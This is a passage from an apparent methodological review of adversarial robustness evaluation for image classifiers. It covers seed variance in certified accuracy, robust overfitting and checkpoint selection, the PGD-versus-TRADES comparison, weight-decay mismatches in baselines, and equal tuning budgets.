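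The spread between seeds also depends on the radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008 the mean certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Le and Cao chose radii that run from a high certified share to a low one, so small differences between networks show up most in the middle of the range. If each network's certified share falls along the same curve and the seed only shifts that curve left or right, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, or 14% of the radius. Even this is probably too high, because an average of shifted curves is flatter than any one of them. Reporting that seeds change the radius a network can tolerate by a seventh would have described the same data less alarmingly. At a much smaller radius the verifier would certify nearly every image for all ten networks, and at a much larger one hardly any, so the spread would shrink towards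 zero in both cases.

All of these radii are far smaller than the 0.1 and 0.3 that papers on certified training usually use to test MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.007 is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Le and Cao rescaled their images and don't give the units of the radius, so the real change to each pixel may be even smaller.

Le and Cao count only the proofs and don't report how often the verifier found a damaging change and how often it ran out of time. An image on which the verifier timed out therefore counts the same as one that an attacker can certainly flip.

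Timeouts are likely to be common for ordinary networks. A typical neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through. If an allowed change to the image can flip the sign of that input, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ combinations. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that ordinary training left more unstable neurons than any other kind they tried. Two equally robust networks might differ slightly in their number of unstable neurons, and the verifier could take four minutes on one and an hour on the other.

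Mao and colleagues also report an extreme example of a time limit lowering certified accuracy. Their PGD-trained MNIST network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.1, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they recorded its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Without attack results for Le and Cao's networks, we can't tell how much of the 28.9-point difference comes from robustness and how much from the time a proof takes.

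### The comparison with eleven published gains

Le and Cao collected 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026, none of which reported confidence intervals, and noted the largest improvement in each. These range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. With only ten networks a standard deviation is uncertain, so they used a chi-square test to ask whether the true one exceeds the largest gain:

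$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_0^2} = \frac{9 \times 28.9^2}{9.85^2} \approx 77$$

Here $n$ is the number of networks, $s$ the measured standard deviation and $\sigma_0$ the published gain. A value this high would occur less than once in a billion tries if the true standard deviation were 9.85 points. The arithmetic is right for MNIST, but the evidence for the frost networks is weak. Their standard deviation of 11.8 isn't significantly above 9.85 (p = 0.17) and is only just significantly above the second-largest gain, 8.5 (p = 0.046). It is also the largest of the six standard deviations. At the other five radii, five of the eleven published gains exceed the standard deviation.

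The larger problem is that the test compares two unrelated quantities. It shows that ordinary digit classifiers vary by more than 9.85 points at a radius of 0.007. But whether a published gain is noise depends on how much the new method and its baseline vary at the radius where the gain was measured, and Le and Cao did not train either of them.

Later measurements give a fair idea of the seed variance for two of the eleven papers, both of which introduced methods of certified training. The CROWN-IBP paper reported the gain of 9.85 points, and the SABR paper reported a gain of 7.26. Mao and colleagues reran each method with three seeds in five settings. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.58 points for CROWN-IBP and between 0.03 and 0.62 for SABR. They used their own code and settings, so the original runs may have varied somewhat more, but the spread would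 have to be more than ten times as large to put those gains in doubt.

### Seed spreads in certified training

The closest match to Le and Cao's design is an appendix to *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues. They also used ten seeds, but trained their networks with a certified training method, interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP passes the range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer and trains on the worst output those ranges permit. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

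| Training | Dataset and radius | Seeds | Mean certified | Standard deviation (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST, 0.007 | 10 | 54.3% | 28.9 | Le and Cao |
| IBP, fully connected | MNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 70.7% | 2.45 | Jovanović and colleagues |
| IBP, convolutional | MNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 86.1% | 0.56 | Jovanović and colleagues |
| IBP, fully connected | FashionMNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 41.5% | 1.82 | Jovanović and colleagues |
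| IBP, convolutional | FashionMNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 51.3% | 0.86 | Jovanović and colleagues |
| Six certified methods | MNIST, 0.3 | 3 each | 93.6% to 93.9% | 0.05 to 0.21 | Mao and colleagues |
| Six certified methods | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3 each | 55.3% to 64.0% | 0.09 to 0.68 | Mao and colleagues |
| Six certified methods | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3 each | 32.5% to 35.3% | 0.18 to 0.62 | Mao and colleagues |
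| Six certified methods | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3 each | 19.9% to 27.5% | 0.19 to 0.42 | Mao and colleagues |

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained their best settings with three seeds each, and the largest standard deviation they found was 0.5 points. Pooling the standard deviations from different methods gives a more precise estimate than three seeds alone. If the six methods in Mao and colleagues' comparison share one true standard deviation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it is about 0.42 points, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70.

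The results of certified training thus seem to vary across seeds by a few tenths of a point on the convolutional networks that recent papers use, and by about 2 points on the older fully connected ones. Timeouts also cause less uncertainty with the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack was at most 3.3 points for the six methods, and two verifiers disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

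A spread of a few tenths of a point still matters when methods are close. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, five of the six methods have three-seed averages within 0.43 points of each other. STAPS ranks fifth of the six in Mao and colleagues' main table, which uses a single seed, but first on the three-seed averages, and neither ranking is very reliable.

The seed used for tuning also tends to score above average. Jovanović and colleagues tuned their MNIST settings on one seed, and it was the best of the ten for both networks, beating the average by 3.3 points on the fully connected one. When they reused the settings on FashionMNIST, the same seed was below average on one network and above average on the other, so the seed itself is not special. Mao and colleagues also tuned with one fixed seed. Their headline figure is higher than the three-seed average in 23 of 30 comparisons, and across all 30 it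 is higher by 0.13 points on average. They add that earlier papers ran three seeds and published the best.

Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they found. This rule is lenient when each method is trained only once. If two equally good methods both had that standard deviation, their results would differ by more than 0.5 points nearly half the time.

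### A repetition that would test the claim

To test whether one of the eleven gains is noise, researchers would have to retrain the new method and its baseline with several seeds each, using the original radius and the same verifier and time limit. They should count proofs, damaging changes and timeouts separately. A paired comparison would also help, because on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 about two-thirds of the test images were certified either for all six of Mao and colleagues' networks or for none.

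If certified training really had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, detecting a gain of 9.85 points would take about 135 runs per method, according to the formula in the previous section. With a standard deviation of 0.42 points, two or three runs per method would be enough to detect that gain, and about a dozen would be enough to detect a gain of half a point.

Such repetitions are rare mainly because they take so much computation. Jovanović and colleagues repeated only IBP because the other methods required too much. Training and certifying ten networks with SABR and ten with MTL-IBP, a newer method, would take about eight weeks on one graphics card, based on the times that Mao and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The verifier takes up most of that time. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 didn't change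 which settings performed best. For SABR at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

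## Early stopping and the contest between PGD training and TRADES

The original comparison between PGD training and TRADES set a late PGD checkpoint against an early TRADES one. More seeds would not have corrected this, because every repetition would have had the same mismatch. Rice and colleagues exposed the problem in 2020 by training to the end and measuring robust accuracy on the test images throughout.

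### The learning curve

The CIFAR-10 experiment used PGD training on a wide residual network, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% at the peak to 86.6% at the end. The drop in robust test accuracy therefore can't be detected from the training loss or clean accuracy.

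Attacking the training images with PGD exposes the collapse of single-step training but not robust overfitting, in which the network loses robustness only on new images.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall (points) | Clean accuracy, best and final checkpoint |
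|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8%, 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1%, 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7%, 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0%, 49.5% |

Unstable training may account for part of the fall in the ImageNet row. Rice and colleagues continued training a released network, which began at 33.6% robust accuracy, instead of training one from scratch. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.4 in the other three rows. (These figures measure variation across the epochs of one run, not variation across seeds.) Clean accuracy also dropped by 13.5 points, which happened in none of the other rows.

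The size of the decline also depends on the threat model. When Rice and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.7 points. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is also milder at a limit of 2/255 than at larger limits.

Several obvious remedies failed to stop the decline in robust accuracy. Gradually lowering the learning rate gave smoother curves, but they still declined, and from a lower peak. Doubling the network's width raised the peak to 58.2% and the final accuracy to 51.2%, still a drop of 7 points. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. Both reduced the decline, but they ended at 51.2% and 50.9%, while plain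 PGD training stopped near its peak reached 53.1%.

### Four comparisons from two runs

Rice and colleagues also ran the released TRADES code for the full 200 epochs, with the learning-rate schedule that Mądry and colleagues had used for PGD training. The published robust accuracy of TRADES was 56.6%. In the rerun, the best checkpoint reached 55.9% under Zhang and colleagues' attack and 55.0% under Rice and colleagues' own, which was slightly stronger. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 49.4%. The table shows results for both methods under the stronger attack.

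| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

The choice of checkpoint determines which method wins and by how much. PGD training is ahead by 1.8 points when we compare the best checkpoints, but TRADES is ahead by 0.8 at the end of training. The original comparison in effect used the best TRADES checkpoint and the final PGD one, which puts TRADES ahead by 6.4 points. Comparing the best PGD checkpoint with the final TRADES one would put PGD training ahead by 7.4.

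The two like-for-like comparisons show that PGD training can match the published TRADES result without changing its loss. They don't establish which method is better, because each uses a single run per method and the weight decay probably also differed.

Fixing the number of epochs also selects a checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on its original schedule, the best checkpoint in 100 epochs came just after the first learning-rate cut, which is where the released code stops. Readers told only that training lasted 76 epochs can't tell whether the researchers fixed that number in advance or found it by watching the test accuracy. Rice and colleagues think it was the latter.

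They give a similar example from single-step training. A 50-epoch run in which the learning rate rose and then fell back to zero ended at 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (46.3%). The shorter run didn't require selecting a checkpoint, but its length had to be chosen carefully, because too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought the decline back.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

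Picking the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy inflates the score on average, because that checkpoint scores highest partly by chance on those test images. The best-checkpoint figures in both tables above have this flaw, as Rice and colleagues acknowledge.

Their remedy was to hold out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attack them during training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. On ResNet-18, that checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

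A held-out set of 1,000 images is enough to detect the decline, which is several points deep. The standard error is about 1.6 points, but much of it cancels because the checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, as in the paired comparison of two networks. The held-out images can't reliably rank checkpoints close to the peak, but choosing the wrong one of those makes very little difference.

In this run, selecting on the test set inflated the result by about 0.2 points, far too little to explain the disputed gap between PGD training and TRADES. Reusing test images does more harm when researchers also tune hyperparameters on them, as some did in certified training, because they then choose among many runs.

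Early stopping sacrifices some clean accuracy because, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out, clean accuracy is still improving when robust accuracy peaks. In the first three rows of the dataset table, stopping at the peak lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 6.6 to 8.2 points.

### Best checkpoints and noisy curves

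Validation images don't solve every problem with best-checkpoint scores. Rice and colleagues also added 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels to the training data, again on ResNet-18. Robust accuracy no longer declined much, but it fluctuated between epochs over a range of almost 10 points, even after training had converged. The last five epochs averaged 52.9% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. The extra images therefore beat early stopping alone (53.1%) by more than 6 points when scored by the best checkpoint, but were no better when scored by the final average.

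A method can get a high best score just because its scores fluctuate between epochs. Suppose two methods have the same average score after convergence, but the standard deviation between epochs is 0.4 points for one and 4.3 for the other. If we take the best of ten independent checkpoints from each, the expected gain over the average is 1.54 standard deviations, as with the best of ten seeds. That is about 0.6 points for the steadier method and 6.6 for the noisier one. The gap in Rice and colleagues' run was 6.9 points.

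Choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 validation images would remove very little of this advantage. Measurement error on those images is small compared with swings of 4.3 points, so the noisy method would still gain about 6.2 points in the example. The gain is real for somebody who needs one robust network, because the selected checkpoint does perform better on new images. But it is misleading as evidence about the method, because the score depends on how much the curve fluctuates and how many checkpoints the researchers examined.

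Later work suggests that the extra images do help. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) trained ten networks with the extra images and ten without, choosing every checkpoint on validation data. The networks with extra images also used much larger batches. Mean accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 50.80% without the extra images and 58.41% with them, and the networks that had them varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If their curves had been as noisy as the one Rice and colleagues saw, the best of ten checkpoints would have varied by about 2.5 points from run to run.

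A fair comparison therefore needs the same checkpoint selection rule for both methods. Researchers should use the same held-out validation images, attack them in the same way and at the same intervals, and score the selected checkpoint on the test set only once. They should also report the final accuracy, preferably averaged over the last several epochs. The selected checkpoint's score estimates the accuracy a user can get by selecting carefully, and the difference between it and the final accuracy shows how much the result depends on selection.

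### PGD training and TRADES under one rule

Gowal and colleagues also repeated the comparison, training the same wide residual network with PGD training and with TRADES. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images. They then tested both checkpoints on the full test set, once with a 40-step PGD attack and once with a much stronger combination of attacks, including parts of AutoAttack.

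| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD | Under the strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| PGD training with a limit of 9.6/255 | 83.60% | not given | 51.81% |

The two methods perform equally well under the weaker attack, much as Rice and colleagues had found, but TRADES leads by 1.1 points under the stronger attacks. The PGD figure is the mean of ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, so seed variance is unlikely to explain the lead. For other settings, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one with the better validation score, which would add at most 0.13 points given this spread between seeds. Gowal and colleagues concluded that Rice and colleagues were wrong to call the methods equal.

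But TRADES has 2.1 points lower clean accuracy than PGD training, and PGD training can also gain robustness by giving up some clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues raised the limit on the changes used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and kept the limit used in testing at 8/255. This brought PGD training within 0.1 points of TRADES in robust accuracy, with clean accuracy still 0.9 points higher (last row of the table). They report that larger limits did not help TRADES in the same way, possibly because its loss already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

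With the extra images, TRADES kept more of its lead, scoring 59.45% against 58.77% for PGD training with the larger limit. On this evidence, the advantage of TRADES is between zero and about one percentage point, down from nearly 10 in the original comparison. Its size depends on the data and on how researchers tune PGD training.

### The attack used for selection

A shared selection rule can still favour one method if the validation attack works badly on some of that method's networks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 and chose the checkpoints with 10-step PGD. Of two networks that differed only in the seed, one scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other looked better under PGD, at 28.7%, but scored only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

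Training had made the second network's gradients useless to the attacker. Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack that queries the network without using gradients, cut its accuracy to 12.2%. A researcher who ranked seeds or checkpoints by PGD accuracy would have picked this network over the sound one.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a TRADES weight of 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. With a weight of 6 and batches of 128, the settings behind the main TRADES result, one of ten was unstable. Instability was less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Some unstable runs later recovered without intervention. This makes best-checkpoint selection riskier, because it can select an earlier epoch at which PGD accuracy was falsely high.

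The released TRADES network has much less of this fault. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy as 56.61% under the original 20-step attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack. The difference is 3.5 points, compared with 18 for Li and colleagues' unstable network. Testing the validation images with a gradient-free attack as well would catch the worst cases.

### Later remedies and their checkpoints

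Researchers have since looked for ways to prevent the decline instead of stopping before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined training on a network's own softened outputs with averaging of its weights. Weight averaging, the more widely used of the two, keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the weights $\theta$ and updates it after every training step:

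$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The number $\tau$ is slightly below 1, so the average changes slowly. At test time the averaged weights replace the trained ones. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, this added 1.41 points to the robust accuracy of PGD training, more than switching to TRADES did. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. If a new method uses weight averaging and its baseline doesn't, both the higher peak and the easier choice of checkpoint confound the comparison.

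Averaging weights doesn't remove robust overfitting, because the older, more robust weights gradually drop out of the average. According to *MEAT* (2024), the averaged network's robustness eventually declines as fast as an ordinary network's. Similarly, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, 2021) reports that perturbing the weights during training reduces the decline, but researchers still need to stop early.

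Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got better results by combining averaging with CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. Without averaging, CutMix had about the same best score as ordinary crops and flips, as Rice and colleagues had found for cutout and mixup. But its robust accuracy did not decline after the peak, so the running average combined many good networks instead of mixing in worse ones. With averaging, robust accuracy kept improving throughout training and ended about 3 points above a baseline that also used averaging. Best-checkpoint scores for CutMix alone would not have shown this benefit. Rebuffi and colleagues chose all their checkpoints on 1,024 validation images.

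Several recent papers follow at least part of the rule. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and the last one for PGD training, TRADES and two other methods. One of the other two, BETA-AT, treats the attack and the training as two linked optimisation problems. It performs about as well as the other methods at the best checkpoint and much better at the last, so its advantage is that its robustness doesn't decline with further training. If the table had included only the last checkpoints, readers would have concluded that BETA-AT greatly increases the robustness a model can reach.

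*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes early stopping on validation images attacked with PGD, followed by a final test with AutoAttack and a stronger version of PGD, which keeps checkpoint selection separate from final scoring.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) shows the same problem with Muon, a newer alternative to ordinary gradient descent. Muon speeds up early adversarial training, but the last checkpoint can be far worse than the best one when an image counts as correct only if the network withstands several types of attack. The paper recommends selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy under all those attacks together. Selecting by clean accuracy or by accuracy under a single type of attack could pick the wrong epoch.

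Pan's method for single-step training also uses the held-out images to decide when to reset the weights, so they affect training as well as the choice of checkpoint. A baseline that uses those images only for early stopping gets less information from them. To separate the benefit of the reset from the benefit of the extra information, researchers would have to let the baseline use the same images in a comparable way, such as restarting from its last good checkpoint when performance drops on them, and keep the test images out of both procedures.

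## Weight decay and undertuned baselines

Even when researchers choose checkpoints for PGD training and TRADES by the same rule, other training settings can differ. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. Pang and colleagues noticed that Rice and colleagues' PGD networks were much more robust than those of Mądry and colleagues, even without early stopping. This prompted them to survey the settings in 21 papers.

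In its simplest form, weight decay adds a pull towards zero to each update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla_\theta L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The values of $\lambda$ are tiny, but the pull acts at every update, and momentum (which carries 90% of each update over into the next) makes it about ten times stronger. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, the pull alone would shrink the weights by about 18% per epoch on CIFAR-10 if $\lambda$ is 0.0005, and by about 4% if it is 0.0001.

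Nine of the 21 papers used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 spread from Mądry and colleagues' work, since 0.0005 is a common choice in deep learning generally. The learning-rate schedules also differed in length, and while most papers cut the rate in steps, two lowered it gradually along a cosine curve.

### The effect on robust accuracy

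Pang and colleagues then trained the same networks with each of the three values. They used PGD training for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD. WRN-34-10 is the wide residual network that many of these papers use, and WRN-34-20 is twice as wide.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
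| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On the smaller network, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7.2 points of accuracy under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. The abstract's "more than 7%" is the PGD figure. Doubling the network's width added only 1.1 points under AutoAttack at the highest weight decay.

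Clean accuracy on the smaller network stayed within 0.3 points across the three values, so a researcher who tuned weight decay by clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found that the three values also gave similar accuracy in ordinary training, so experience with ordinary training would not have helped either. Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, but only upward from 0.0005 in factors of ten, so they did not test the lower values that more than half of the 21 papers used.

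Earlier robust overfitting doesn't fully explain the gap, although Pang and colleagues tested this with only one earlier schedule. With a low weight decay, the network learns faster and starts to overfit sooner, possibly before the learning rate drops at epoch 100. For the two lower values, they moved the drop to epoch 40, just before overfitting set in. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

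These experiments cover one dataset and one perturbation limit, and nearly all of them are single runs. Pang and colleagues also seem to have chosen checkpoints on the test images, which would inflate every row a little. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a difference of 5.8 points. When they repeated one TRADES setting with five seeds at each of two nearly equal limits, 8/255 and 0.031, the standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.24 points. The effect of weight decay on CIFAR-10 is therefore well established, but they acknowledge that the best value could differ on other datasets.

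### PGD training and TRADES at matched weight decay

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, and combining their results gives several comparisons with PGD training. All the figures below are for WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255.

| Comparison | PGD training | TRADES | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 0.0005, TRADES at its original 0.0002 | 52.19% | 51.54% | PGD training by 0.65 points |
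| Both at 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | TRADES by 2.2 points |
| Both at 0.0005 | 51.93% | 53.80% | TRADES by 1.9 points |
| PGD at 0.0002, TRADES at 0.0005 | 48.72% | 53.83% | TRADES by 5.1 points |

(The figures for a given weight decay vary slightly because of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. When computing training attacks, it can use either the current batch or a running average of earlier ones. Both methods use the same mode in each of the last three rows. The first row keeps the mode that each group had originally used.)

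PGD training leads only in the first row, where it has the higher weight decay. That lead is also the least certain. Assuming the typical seed standard deviation of 0.2 points for each method, it is 2.3 standard errors, while TRADES leads by more than six standard errors at matched weight decay.

Early stopping explains less of Rice and colleagues' result than it first seemed to. At a weight decay of 0.0002, the best checkpoint of PGD training has 52.1% accuracy under 10-step PGD, and TRADES has 54.6%. Stopping early without also raising the weight decay would have left PGD training 2.5 points behind TRADES.

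Even with weight decay matched, the results don't show that TRADES is better overall, because its clean accuracy is 1.6 and 1.9 points lower than that of PGD training in the two matched rows. Gowal and colleagues found that PGD training could close most of a similar robustness gap by using slightly larger perturbations, which Pang and colleagues didn't try.

The paper overstates how much TRADES gains from the higher weight decay. Its text reports an improvement of about 4 points under AutoAttack, but the six matched pairs in its tables show gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points, averaging 2.8. Only the largest gain, on WRN-34-20, is close to 4.

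This one change moved TRADES to the top of the AutoAttack list of CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data. But the networks it overtook had been trained with their published settings. Friendly adversarial training, a 2020 method that weakens the attack used in training, had scored 53.5% on WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0002. Retuned TRADES averaged 53.9% on the same architecture. A higher weight decay might have helped friendly adversarial training just as much, so this comparison has an undertuned baseline too.

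### Shared settings can favour one method

Pang and colleagues respond to these inconsistencies with a standard recipe for CIFAR-10, including a weight decay of 0.0005 and a batch size of 128. A shared recipe prevents accidental differences like those they found, but comparisons are still unfair if the settings suit one method better than another. Their own experiments include several cases where this happens.

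Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD training but only 1.1 for the single-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter. PGD training's apparent advantage over this faster method therefore depends on the weight decay used for both, growing from 5.7 points at 0.0002 to 8.1 at 0.0005.

Using the same weight decay for every method can also make an alternative fail. Pang and colleagues tried replacing the usual activation function, which sets negative signals to zero, with others such as ELU. Several of these gave much worse networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, so they used 0.00005 instead. ELU then reached 52.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.6% for the usual function. A comparison with identical settings would have made ELU look nearly useless.

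Other settings depend on each other. For example, Pang and colleagues lost 6.4 points by using batches of 512 instead of 128, but only 1.1 points when they also raised the learning rate in proportion. The same weight decay can also have different effects in different optimisers. In the usual implementation of AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, the weights shrink at each step by the weight decay times the learning rate. With the learning rate of 0.0001 that Pang and colleagues used for AdamW, a weight decay of 0.0005 would shrink the weights about 10,000 times more slowly than it does in their standard setup. They don't give a separate weight decay for AdamW, so this slower shrinkage may be part of the reason AdamW scored 6 points below the standard optimiser on ResNet-18.

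Researchers often train baselines with the new method's settings. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, the baselines use the proposed method's learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and keep the method-specific settings from their original papers. This removes the mismatch in weight decay, but TRADES keeps a trade-off weight that Zhang and colleagues chose under different conditions, while the weight on the new loss term was tuned on validation images.

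Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, applied shared settings on a larger scale. They reimplemented more than twenty methods, most of them fast alternatives to PGD training, and ran each with three seeds. Every method used a weight decay of 0.0005, 100 epochs and batches of 128. In his study of single-step training, Pan took the results for existing methods from this benchmark.

The benchmark includes PGD training with and without weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, it scores 44.3% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it. Fourteen of the 19 other methods beat the lower score by at least a point, but none reaches the higher one. A paper that compared against only the lower score could report a clear win for almost any of those fourteen. The lower score is also weak by older standards, since Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 48.5% in 2020 with the same weight decay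 and no averaging.

Pan and Yao apply weight averaging and label smoothing (which replaces all-or-nothing training labels with softer ones) to every method, and argue that this gives no method an advantage. That is true only if every method benefits equally. Averaging seems to add 6.2 points to PGD training in this benchmark, while Gowal and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points on a larger network with a different schedule. The benchmark doesn't compare the fast methods with and without averaging under otherwise matching settings, so their gain is unknown.

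NuAT's low score on CIFAR-100 may be due to fixed settings rather than an inability to handle harder data. The method penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, measured with the nuclear norm, a measure of matrix size. It scores 50.1% on CIFAR-10, the best result of any fast method in the benchmark, but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaging reaches 26.9%.

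Pan found the same failure in his own method, which also uses a nuclear-norm penalty. With a penalty weight of 4.0, which helps on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed to 11.2%. A weight of 1.0 raised it to 26.6%, and further tuning brought it to 27.15%. A smaller weight might also improve NuAT's result, though this would need testing. Pan's table compares a method he retuned for CIFAR-100 with a similar method that may have the wrong penalty weight. He also tried several weights before getting his 0.25-point lead over PGD training with averaging.

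### Equal tuning budgets

Comparisons of optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights, face the same problem. A learning rate that works for one optimiser can be useless for another, so using the same rate for both would be unfair. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) propose defining an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings, which describes where a user should look for good values. To compare two optimisers, they draw the same number of settings from each one's distribution, train with each setting, and compare the best results.

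The number of settings tried is the tuning budget. Suppose that a method has $K$ possible settings, ordered from the lowest accuracy $a_1$ to the highest $a_K$, and let $F_k$ be the probability that a random draw gives one of the first $k$. The expected best accuracy after $B$ independent draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } B] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\big(F_k^{\,B} - F_{k-1}^{\,B}\big), \qquad F_0 = 0$$

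In Pang and colleagues' results, PGD training on WRN-34-10 reaches 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with three different weight decay values. If we draw the value according to how often the 21 papers used each one, the cumulative probabilities are $F_1 = 4/21$, $F_2 = 13/21$ and $F_3 = 1$. One draw then gives 49.6% on average, the best of two gives 50.8%, and the best of five gives 51.9%. If a researcher tries five values for a "new" method and one for the baseline, the new method will be ahead by an average of 2.3 points even if both are PGD training.

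Comparing optimisers only by their best result after unlimited tuning hides how hard each one is to tune. Teja S and colleagues describe one optimiser that performs best, but only in a narrow range of settings, and another that performs nearly as well across almost all settings. A user who can run only a few trials should usually choose the second. On their nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even with large tuning budgets.

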